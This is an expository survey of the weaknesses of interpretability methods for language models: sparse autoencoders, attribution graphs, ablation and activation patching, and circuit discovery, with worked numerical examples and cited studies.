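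A broad entry can also disappear when the dictionary gets larger. In what researchers call feature splitting, separate entries for Siamese, Persian and Maine Coon cats may replace a single entry for cats. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. It broke an entry for "Einstein" down into broader concepts: "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Neither description is obviously the right one. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose the dictionary size that suits their task, or to look for basic units by other means.

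### Google DeepMind's negative results

An imperfect dictionary might still be useful. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this on detecting when a user wants a chatbot to help with something harmful. They compared ordinary linear probes, which use all the activations, with probes that could use only a few dictionary entries. They expected the restricted probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a few meaningful entries should give a probe fewer accidental patterns to learn.

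The unfamiliar prompts included new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards, and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one to rewrite a dangerous-sounding text in capital letters. The ordinary probes were nearly perfect even on these prompts. A probe on a single entry could not fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 entries did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

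The team also trained ordinary linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations, and these probes did worse on unfamiliar prompts too. The reconstructions had therefore lost some of the relevant information, so the restriction to a few entries was not the only cause of the failure.

The autoencoders did help the researchers notice that formatting in their data, such as a closing bracket, accidentally revealed the answer. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues matched this sort of result with simpler methods in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Smith and colleagues decided to give research on improving sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They thought the field had invested too much in the method, though they expected it to remain helpful for investigating puzzling behaviour.

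### Replies and improvements

In a published exchange about these results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiment tested the wrong claim. It tested whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few concepts, and he argued that this might be false, so even a perfect dictionary might not give better probes. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the decision rested on many disappointing results, and that such a large gap suggested the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts.

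Marks is right about the probes restricted to a few entries, but his argument doesn't cover the information lost in the reconstructions, which is a fault in the dictionary itself. That fault may depend partly on the training text. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders trained on text in a chat format had a good entry for refusing harmful requests, but those trained on general text did not.

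Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) point out in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that in the tasks where sparse autoencoders did badly, researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. They recommend using sparse autoencoders to discover concepts nobody had thought of, such as what makes people click on some news headlines and not others. Researchers can check such a discovery on new headlines. But that check tests how readers respond to headlines, and it would succeed even if the language model did not use the concept.

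Peng, Kleinberg and Garg later gave the most direct defence. Their theory predicts that a small dictionary will contain the most common features and that larger ones will keep these and add rarer ones. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 entries on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the entries in dictionaries with 4,096 entries had a match in all five larger sizes. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26–59% of entries matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard statistical method.

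The theory also predicts that a broad entry that disappears as the dictionary grows should return once the dictionary is large enough to hold both the general feature and the specific ones. Examples of this appeared among entries for places, species and the beginnings of words, which is good evidence that splitting sometimes depends on dictionary size. This doesn't contradict Paulo and Belrose, who also found that smaller dictionaries were more consistent and that frequently active entries were more likely to be shared. But the examples come from text embeddings, which are not the same as the activations inside a model that is writing an answer. Entries can also persist because of patterns in the text that a random network would also preserve.

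Some newer designs target absorption. A Matryoshka autoencoder trains nested dictionaries together, so that a small set of entries has to reconstruct the activations by itself before a larger set adds detail. This discourages specific entries from taking over the general ones. Smith and colleagues thought the Matryoshka design had made substantial progress on absorption, but it was one of the three designs that recovered only 7–9% of Korznikov and colleagues' artificial features. As of November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists absorption and instability between random starts among the failures of sparse autoencoders.

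### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in a network, but not how the network gets from one layer to the next. A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and decoder, but it takes the input to a layer's neurons and learns to reproduce their output. In a cross-layer transcoder, an entry that reads from one layer can contribute to the output of several later ones. Researchers replace the original neurons with transcoders to build a replacement model, a more readable network that imitates the original.

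For a given prompt, researchers can then calculate how much each active entry contributed to later entries and to the answer. They draw this as an attribution graph, with the entries as points and the contributions as arrows between them.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses a well-known example. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The attribution graph showed a feature labelled "Texas" active between the prompt and the answer, which suggests two steps: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. The model could instead have associated Dallas directly with Austin.

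Researchers can't settle this from the graph alone, because its entries and arrows describe the replacement model. The replacement model also makes errors, which researchers often correct by adding error terms. Suppose the original layer's output is (3, 4) and the transcoder's is (2.5, 4.2). The error term is the difference, (0.5, −0.2), and adding it to the transcoder's output makes the two match exactly. This match isn't evidence that the graph is right, because the error term is defined to produce it. Sharkey and colleagues observe that error terms contain everything the readable entries miss. If an important step happens in an error term, the graph shows only an arrow from an unlabelled point.

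The Anthropic researchers therefore tested the two-step explanation on the original model. They suppressed the "Texas" entry's direction in its activations and added the one for "California". The model answered "Sacramento". If it had associated Dallas directly with Austin and ignored the state, the change should have had no such effect. Because the answer came from the original model, the test could have contradicted the graph. Šekrst and Geld consider this the best standard available, though they note that it reduces but does not remove the dependence on the replacement model. The direction the researchers changed still came from the transcoder.

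The swap doesn't establish that "Texas" is the right label. The result would have been the same if the entry meant "the answer is Austin" and the other one meant "the answer is Sacramento". One way to tell is to ask the model for the largest city in the state that contains Dallas and make the same swap. If the entries represent states, the answer should change from Houston to Los Angeles, not Sacramento.

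Forcing "California" into the activations also doesn't show how much the original answer depended on the state. The model might also associate Dallas directly with Austin, and both routes might normally contribute. The intervention could be strong enough to override the direct route, so a changed answer wouldn't show that this route was absent.

The result also covers only one prompt. Researchers usually judge a replacement model by how closely its outputs match the original's. Without a proven limit on the replacement's error, agreement on the prompts tested doesn't guarantee agreement on others. Šekrst and Geld add that each graph takes a lot of human work, so researchers can examine only a tiny share of the prompts a widely used model answers.

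## What ablation and activation patching do and do not show

In experiments like the swap of "Texas" for "California", researchers change something inside the network and observe the output, so they can test whether the network uses a piece of information. The results can still mislead because they come from an altered network, while the claim is usually about how the network runs normally.

### How the interventions work

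In an ablation, researchers run the network on an input, replace the activations of one component with something uninformative, and let the later layers compute as usual. Then they compare the output with that of an unaltered run. There are three common replacements:

- Zero ablation sets the activations to zero.
- Mean ablation sets them to their average over many inputs.
- Resampled ablation copies them from a run on some other input, usually several times with different inputs.

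Zero ablation sets an activation to zero, which may be a very unusual value for it. If a neuron's activation is always close to 10 and the next layer's bias subtracts 10, the neuron carries almost no information about the input, but setting it to zero shifts the next layer's total by 10. Mean ablation avoids this shift by using the activation's average, but the average may also be unusual. If an activation is 1 on half of inputs and −1 on the other half, its average is 0, which never occurs. Resampled ablation uses only values that the component produces on real inputs, but its results are noisy. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, used 15 replacements for each prompt and found that the effect varied a lot from one replacement to the next.

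In activation patching, researchers choose the other input deliberately. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example about landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activations of one component.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it normally completes with "Rome".
3. During this second run, overwrite the component's activations with the stored ones.
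4. Check whether the answer changes to "Paris".

If overwriting some of a network's activations changes its output, those activations must have caused the change, because the input and weights stayed the same and nothing else was altered. An intervention is therefore stronger evidence than a correlation, such as a probe's accuracy.

### A patch that works for the wrong reason

A feature may be a direction across many neurons, so researchers often patch one direction and leave the rest of the activations alone. Let *h* be the activations in the run they are changing, *h′* the activations from the other run, and *v* a direction of length 1. Then

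new h = h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

Makelov and colleagues use a tiny network to show how this can go wrong. Its input is a number *x*, its hidden state is (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second entry plus the third. The output always equals *x*, and this value comes from the third entry, because the second is always zero and the output does not depend on the first.

Now patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2:

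v · h′ − v · h = 5/√2 − 1/√2 = 4/√2

new h = (1, 0, 1) + (4/√2) × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (3, 2, 1)

output = 2 × 2 + 1 = 5

The output is 5, the same as if the patch had copied the third entry. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that this direction carries *x* through the network, although the patch did not change the third entry.

Patching only the first entry gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. Patching only the second entry has no effect because it is 0 in both runs. Patching along the combined direction transfers half of the first entry's difference between the runs to the second entry, which does affect the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first entry causally disconnected and the second dormant.

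Ablating the same direction would not expose the mistake. Removing it from (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), which gives an output of 0 and makes the direction look essential. Setting both of the first two entries to zero does expose the mistake, because the state becomes (0, 0, 1) and the output is still 1.

### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small as it completed sentences like "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Earlier research had found that a few attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The neurons in layer 8 seemed to play no significant part.

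The researchers trained a direction in the activations of those neurons so that patching along it between sentences with opposite name orders would make the model favour the wrong name. For comparison, they trained a second direction, this one in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

They measured success with logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. The difference between the logits of two names is the logarithm of the odds between them. It averaged about 3.5 in favour of the right name, or odds of about 33 to 1. The table gives the average percentage by which each patch reduced this difference. A reduction of 100% makes the two names equally likely, and a larger one makes the wrong name more likely.

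| What the patch replaced | Neurons in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| All the activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of that direction that later steps read | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Patching all the neurons in layer 8 slightly strengthened the right answer, but patching one direction among them cut the difference by almost half. Most of that effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues dropped the part of the direction that has no effect on the layer's output. The tiny network showed the same pattern. They also patched a direction in the residual stream, and dropping the part that has no effect on the name-copying heads barely changed the result, so they consider that direction genuine.

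In the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) also trained a direction in a layer of neurons with random weights and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. This worked even better than the original direction. A layer with random weights has learned nothing about names, so a successful patch in a layer is poor evidence that the layer learned to handle names.

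"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" reports directions for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching one could make the model put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but removing the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore eliminated this effect. The paper also proves that for any such patch, a small edit to the layer's weights would change the layer's output in the same way at the patched word. Successfully editing a fact by changing one layer's weights therefore doesn't show that the layer stored it.

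### The reply and the remaining dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, get similar measurements for GPT-2 but reject the word "illusion". They have a stake in the dispute because they developed the search method that found these directions. Geiger is also an author of the 2024 conference version of the original paper.

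One objection to the check in the last row of the table is that it would also classify a good direction as an illusion. In the tiny network, everyone agrees that (0, 0, 1) is a good direction. Its component along the output weights is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this component raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, while patching along the full direction raises it to 5.

That result depends on the length of the shortened direction, about 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1, as the original code does, makes the output 5 again. The misleading direction, treated the same way, gives 2.6 without rescaling and 5 with it. So neither version of the check can identify the misleading direction in a network this small. In GPT-2 the check did distinguish the neurons from the residual stream, but Wu and colleagues are right that failing it is not enough to show that a direction is misleading.

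Their deeper objection is that the misleading direction does carry *x*. One can rewrite the tiny network's output as

x − x + x

In the sum *x* − *x* + *x*, the first *x* comes from the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, the −*x* from (1, −1, 0)/√2, and the last *x* from the third entry. The patch changes only the first term, from 1 to 5, so the output becomes 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. In this description, the patch reveals a real contribution that the −*x* term normally cancels.

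Makelov and colleagues had raised this possibility themselves, but they think it unlikely that strong contributions cancel almost exactly in layer after layer, and the experiment with random weights supports them. They also admit that nobody has a good definition of the true explanation against which to judge an illusion. Both descriptions give the right output for every input and every intervention on the hidden state. Predicting the effects of interventions requires the cancelling terms, which the simplest account of normal running leaves out.

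The two groups also disagree about the size of the effect in GPT-2. Patching the direction in the neurons made the model prefer the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues see 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They add that percentages based on logits can exaggerate an effect, since a fall in the right answer's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% counts as a reduction of about 50%. But GPT-2 started from a much stronger preference. Cutting a logit difference of 3.5 by 46.7% lowers the odds in favor of the right name from about 33:1 to about 6.5:1. This is a substantial change for one direction in one layer, even though the model still prefers the right name.

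Their criticism of the experiment on facts is harder to answer because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Each direction only had to make the model return one particular answer, so it would probably not work for other facts, and its success on the training pair is weak evidence. The experiment on names is better because it tested the directions on new names, objects and sentence patterns.

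### Compensation after ablation

A component may be important even if ablating it has little effect, because other components can compensate for its loss. McGrath and colleagues studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played.

Researchers in one study measured the importance of each layer in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with all other layers held at their normal activations. The total effect is the change in that logit when they replaced the layer's output and let later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer should also disrupt later layers.

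In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. Some late layers of neurons, which normally push the top answer's logit down, also pushed it down less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, ablating a layer that directly adds 10 to the logit would make it seem to add only 3.

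Ablation can completely fail to reveal a component's contribution if a backup compensates for its loss. Suppose a network's output is *x* plus a backup that is 0 unless *x* is missing. If *x* normally supplies 4, and the backup supplies 4 when *x* is ablated, the output is 4 both before and after the ablation, even though *x* originally supplied all of it.

Earlier researchers suspected that compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, which ruled it out as the general cause, but they did not find the real one. Reporting only direct effects does not solve the problem, because early layers had a large total effect but almost no direct effect, since they act mainly through later layers. An ablation study is more informative if it reports both effects and shows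 which later components changed.

Later layers can counteract earlier ones even when no one has intervened on the network. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven families of language models, many layers partly reverse what the previous layer added to the residual stream. The cosine similarity between the two contributions averaged about −0.2 and reached −0.4 in places. It was not negative at the start of training but became negative during training.

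The researchers then varied the strength of one layer's contribution. When they doubled it, the next layer counteracted it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often added something similar in its place, much as in McGrath and colleagues' experiments. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer outputs several candidate features and the next layer removes those that do not fit the context, but they did not test this. If they are right, ablating a feature found in one layer's output might have little effect because the next layer would have removed it anyway.

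### Activations that never occur in normal running

In the tiny network, the first and third entries of the hidden state are always equal and the second is always zero, so no input can produce the patched state (3, 2, 1). The patch shows what the output weights would do with that state, which may have little to do with how the network handles real inputs.

Similarly, in GPT-2, the output of the neurons in layer 8 depended only weakly on the order of the names before the patch, but strongly and in the opposite direction afterwards. Patrawala and colleagues also warn that their own experiment, which removes or doubles a layer's whole contribution, creates states that do not occur in training or normal use. Deletion tests on photographs have the same problem.

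Researchers can check whether the patched activations fall within the range that ordinary inputs produce. This would catch the 2 in the second entry, but it would miss some unusual states. For example, activations copied from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower are normal in that sentence but may be very unusual in the middle of one about the Colosseum.

### Choosing the other input and the measure

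The difference between the two inputs determines what a patch can reveal. Suppose a component encodes a landmark's city. Patching its activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "The Colosseum is in" should change the answer. Patching it into "The Louvre is in" would not, because the answer to both is "Paris", and someone might wrongly conclude that the component plays no part. Makelov and colleagues compared sentences that differed only in the order of the names, so their patches tested for name order and not for the names themselves.

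The result of a patching experiment also depends on how success is measured. The same patch in layer 8 of GPT-2 scored 46.7% by logit difference and 4.2% by changed answers. Probabilities would give a third impression, since a rise from 99% to 99.9% looks small but multiplies the odds by about ten. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) examines how results depend on the measure and on how researchers corrupt the input. Researchers who try several combinations and report only the most striking one face the same problem as those who test thousands of voxels without correcting for multiple comparisons.

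Averaging over prompts can also hide large effects. If a component raises the right answer's logit by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half, its average effect is zero. Plotting the effect for each prompt, as McGrath and colleagues did, reveals such cases.

Mixed effects can also arise when the measured outcome has little room to change. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, patched activations between matched requests with different moral content. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect on refusal was positive for some pairs and negative for others, with a median of +0.029 and a standard deviation of 0.31. The model already refused between 83% and 100% of the morally objectionable requests, so its tendency to refuse could hardly rise. The same patch consistently changed a second outcome that it should affect, the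 model's moral judgments of the requests, which showed that the problem was the refusal measure and not the patch.

### Positive controls and other checks

Reblitz-Richardson documents six measurement failures from research on how language models refuse harmful requests and represent morality. All six produced plausible numbers that at first looked like findings.

One measurement was supposed to show whether a direction, such as the one for refusing a request, lies within a small group of directions that represent morality. The score is 1 if the direction lies entirely within the group and 0 if it is at right angles to every direction in the group. A low score for refusal would suggest that the model's refusals have little to do with its representation of morality.

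Reblitz-Richardson tested the measurement on positive controls. These were directions already known to represent morality, held out of the group one at a time, so they should have scored high. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, at the token just before the answer begins, they scored between 0.40 and 0.47. Of random directions with the same overall spread as the model's activations, 5% scored above 0.557. By the usual standard, then, the measurement could not detect morality at that token even in directions that represent it, so a low score for refusal there would have been uninformative.

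The likely reason is that the activations at that token vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, and the group of moral directions takes up three of them. A typical random direction should therefore score about √(3/15), or 0.45, which is what the positive controls scored. At tokens within the request, the activations vary in many more dimensions, and the controls scored above the baseline.

Another failure came from splitting a change in the residual stream into the contributions of individual components. The contributions should have added up to the actual change, but they added up to 3.05 times as much. OLMo-3 rescales each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, and the calculation had left out that step. Including it brought the total to 0.9999 times the actual change. The error had passed the automatic check, which only required a ratio of at least 0.90. The check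 now also rejects ratios above 1.10.

In the third example, the choice of layer affected the result. Reblitz-Richardson compared patches that added harmful content to a request with patches that removed it. A positive score meant that adding harmful content had the larger effect, and a negative score meant that removing it did. At layer 16, Llama scored +0.82 and OLMo −0.20, which suggested that Llama's refusals were easy to trigger and hard to reverse. Repeating the patches at several layers showed that this was wrong. Removing harmful content did reduce Llama's tendency to refuse at layers 8, 12 and 14, but by layer 16 it was too late to affect the decision. At layer 12, Llama scored −0.28 and OLMo −0.54, so the difference between the models was 0.26, down from 1.03 at layer 16.

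The checks themselves can be wrong. Reblitz-Richardson also flags any token where the activations vary in unusually few dimensions, and in one of the four models this check would have ruled out a token at which the positive controls beat the baseline. The evidence comes from a single research program, which established each failure in only one or two of those models. It also includes only the failures that somebody noticed, so we can't use it to estimate how many others went unnoticed.

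## When several circuits explain the same behaviour

Researchers use many ablations and patches to infer a circuit, the part of a network thought to produce some behaviour. Even if all these measurements are sound, several different circuits may fit them equally well.

### Finding and scoring a circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses in the task with Mary and John, where John gives someone a drink and the model has to supply "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. They worked backwards from the output, using a method they call path patching. For each attention head, they replaced the signal it sends directly to the output with the one it would send for a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, and left its influence on other heads unchanged. If the model's preference for "Mary" dropped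 sharply, they added the head to the circuit, then searched in the same way for earlier heads that influence it.

"Interpretability in the Wild" identifies 26 attention heads, in seven groups, that GPT-2 small uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, some steer attention away from the repeated name, and some copy the remaining name to the output. One group normally does little of the copying but takes over if researchers ablate the heads that usually do it.

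To score a circuit C, they set every head outside it to its average activation and measured F(C), the average difference between the logits of the right and wrong names. For the whole model M, F(M) was 3.56. They used three criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small, so that the circuit does the task about as well as the model.
- **Completeness:** |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every set K of the circuit's heads. The circuit and the model should stay alike when researchers remove the same heads from both.
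- **Minimality:** for every head *v* in the circuit, there should be some set K for which removing *v* as well as K changes F a lot.

The circuit's score was 0.46 below the model's, or 87% of it. Every head also passed the minimality check, though for some heads the change was only about 1% of the model's score. Completeness is harder to check, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads produced only small differences between the circuit and the model. But when Wang and colleagues searched for bad cases, they found sets of heads whose removal produced a difference of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's full score.

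A smaller circuit that left out the backup heads and some others differed from the model by only 0.1, so on faithfulness alone it would have scored better than the fuller circuit. Removing random sets of heads quickly showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete.

### Two pathways to one answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a small network to show why faithfulness is not sufficient. The input X is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1, so the output always equals X.

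The possible circuits are {A}, {B}, {A, B} and the empty circuit. To test one, we set everything outside it to 0. With B at 0, the output is "A or 0", which equals X, so {A} scores perfectly. {B} does too, by the same reasoning, and so does {A, B}, because nothing has been removed. Only the empty circuit fails, since its output is always 0.

A researcher might prefer the smallest circuit that works. This rules out {A, B}, the only circuit that contains both working pathways, and leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. No other general preference can break the tie, because swapping the names A and B leaves the network unchanged.

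Directly setting A or B resolves the question. The table gives the output in each case. If a circuit that leaves out a component is correct, setting that component will have no effect.

| | Ordinary run | A set to 1 | B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network | X | 1 | 1 |
| {A} | X | 1 | X |
| {B} | X | X | 1 |
| {A, B} | X | 1 | 1 |

When X is 0, {B} gives the wrong output if A is set to 1, and {A} gives the wrong output if B is set to 1. Only {A, B} matches the network in every case. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion would also show that {A} is incomplete. If we remove A from both the circuit and the network, the circuit outputs 0 while the network still outputs X through B.

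*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that allowing fewer kinds of explanation helps when many fit because the evidence is thin, as often happens with probes. It says researchers need to try more interventions when a network really has several pathways, each sufficient by itself. If some allowed explanation is exactly right, extra interventions can shrink the set of perfect explanations but not enlarge it. We knew which interventions to try in this example, but in a large network a backup pathway may work only on certain inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal it.

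### An exhaustive search in small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit networks that had learned their task by ordinary training. They began with a network that computes XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly when run alone.

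They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count anything above 0.3 as "on", but AND if we raise the threshold to 0.7. Each perfect circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total across all the circuits.

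The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, even though the researchers skipped the larger circuits to save time. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity.

These totals make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Many of the circuits are contained in others, and some of the interpretations exist only because the researchers limited explanations to logic gates. The neuron in the example roughly counts how many inputs are 1, and "OR" and "AND" each capture half of that. With a richer vocabulary, researchers might be able to replace several partial labels with one good one.

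How far the result extends to large models is also uncertain. The researchers trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. That network is still tiny and its task easy, but they reasonably ask anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales to explain why.

### Circuits that change with the data and the settings

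Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can repeat a search and check whether it finds the same circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for three standard tasks in GPT-2 Small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. They used popular methods that use gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, because patching every connection would take too long.

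The researchers measured the similarity of two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 25 connections that share 18 score 18/32, or about 0.56. The average similarity was also about 0.56 when the researchers resampled the same collection of prompts, allowing repeats, and searched again. It was 0.79 with newly generated prompts and 0.80 with reworded ones. They tentatively suggest requiring at least 0.8 on resampled data before calling a circuit stable.

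Part of the variation comes from the model. When measured exactly in GPT-2 Small, the effect of a typical connection varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. With the gradient estimates, the variation was often larger than the average.

The settings mattered even more. One task was to complete a phrase like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. In one version of Llama, two settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections that had only 3 in common, a similarity of 0.086. Both circuits disagreed with the model on about 20% of prompts, so their accuracy gave no reason to prefer either.

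The task with Mary and John gave an even lower similarity, 0.071, but this is weaker evidence. The circuits compared had at most 12 connections and disagreed with the model on roughly 70% of prompts, and such poor explanations can be expected to differ. Méloux and colleagues also caution that unstable results do not prove that several circuits are equally correct, since better estimates or more data might make the searches agree.

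### Matching a network to an algorithm

A circuit shows where a computation happens. To say what the computation is, researchers often propose an algorithm and test whether the network carries it out. Causal abstraction is a formal standard for this. It requires a map τ that translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and a rule that pairs each change to a variable with a change to the activations. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every allowed change,

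τ(state of the network after the change) = state of the algorithm after the matching change

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement does not by itself show where in the network each variable is. A stricter version, constructive causal abstraction, assigns each variable a separate group of neurons.

Researchers usually test the match between an algorithm and a network by swapping values between runs. Suppose the input is four objects, and the answer is "true" if the first pair and the second pair are both equal or both unequal. A natural algorithm computes L (whether the first pair is equal) and R (whether the second pair is equal), then checks whether L and R agree. For the input (p, p, q, q), L and R are both true, so the answer is "true". For (p, q, r, r), L is false. If we run the algorithm on the first input but take L from the second,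 the answer becomes "false". In the network, we copy the activations that supposedly represent L from the second run into the first and see whether the answer also becomes "false".

interchange-intervention accuracy = share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's

This is a stricter test than ablating everything outside a circuit. In the two-pathway network, setting A to 1 is the same as copying A from a run where X is 1, so swaps would rule out both {A} and {B}. But more than one explanation can still get a perfect score. In the XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tried only two of 56 possible algorithms and found 159 ways to place them in the network with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm. Fewer than 2% of the small networks they trained had exactly one such match.

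### When the map does the work

A network may spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers often train an alignment map, which rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers of the same length. They swap some entries of the new list between runs, convert the result back into activations, and let the network finish. They adjust the map until the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible. Most studies allow only linear maps, which in effect rotate the space of activations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear.

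Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit the test is almost empty. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network that meets these conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences and digital images can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer.
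- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The conditions suggest how this is possible. If no two inputs produce the same activations, a complicated enough map can identify the input, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and set the activations so that the network gives that output, which means the map carries out the algorithm regardless of what the network computes.

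The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, so they also tried to train some. They used language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and the task with Mary and John. Their algorithm had one internal variable for the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, even models with random weights reached 100% accuracy. The theorem does not cover this case, because a random model cannot do the task. But training did not always succeed. On the task with four objects, an algorithm that stores the first object stayed near 50% with every kind of map.

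The obvious response is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. In the largest language model tested, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's own ability and came close to perfect only at the end, as it should in a good test. However, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, and the misleading patches that Makelov and colleagues found were also linear.

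A linear test will also miss any variable that a network represents nonlinearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found such a variable in a large pretrained language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have them. This makes linear maps a sensible default for language models, but researchers who use only linear maps are unlikely to find a counterexample.

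Another response is to test the map on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps on some names and tested them on others, accuracy was low. The maps had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than how the model represents their order. Testing on new inputs seems the better safeguard because it does not assume any particular form of representation. However, the new inputs have to be different enough, since the same maps did well on new sentences with familiar names.

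### Statistical tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the informal criteria for a good circuit into statistical tests. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better on about half the inputs. The researchers allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should have no relationship to the full model's performance.
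- **Minimality:** every connection should matter. For comparison, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and measured how much it changed when they removed a connection from one of those. They corrected for testing many connections at once.

The tests covered two circuits that programmers had built into small models by hand and four that researchers had discovered in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
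|---|---|---|---|
| Both hand-built circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Continuing a repeated pattern | fail | pass | pass |
| Naming the next variable in a program's documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect objects (Mary and John) | fail | fail | fail |
| Choosing a later year | fail | fail | fail |

The two circuits that failed every test come from GPT-2 Small, and the others come from smaller models. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the circuit for years, with little effect on faithfulness. The failures are more informative than the passes, because passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no flaw, and the researchers did not measure how often these tests miss one.

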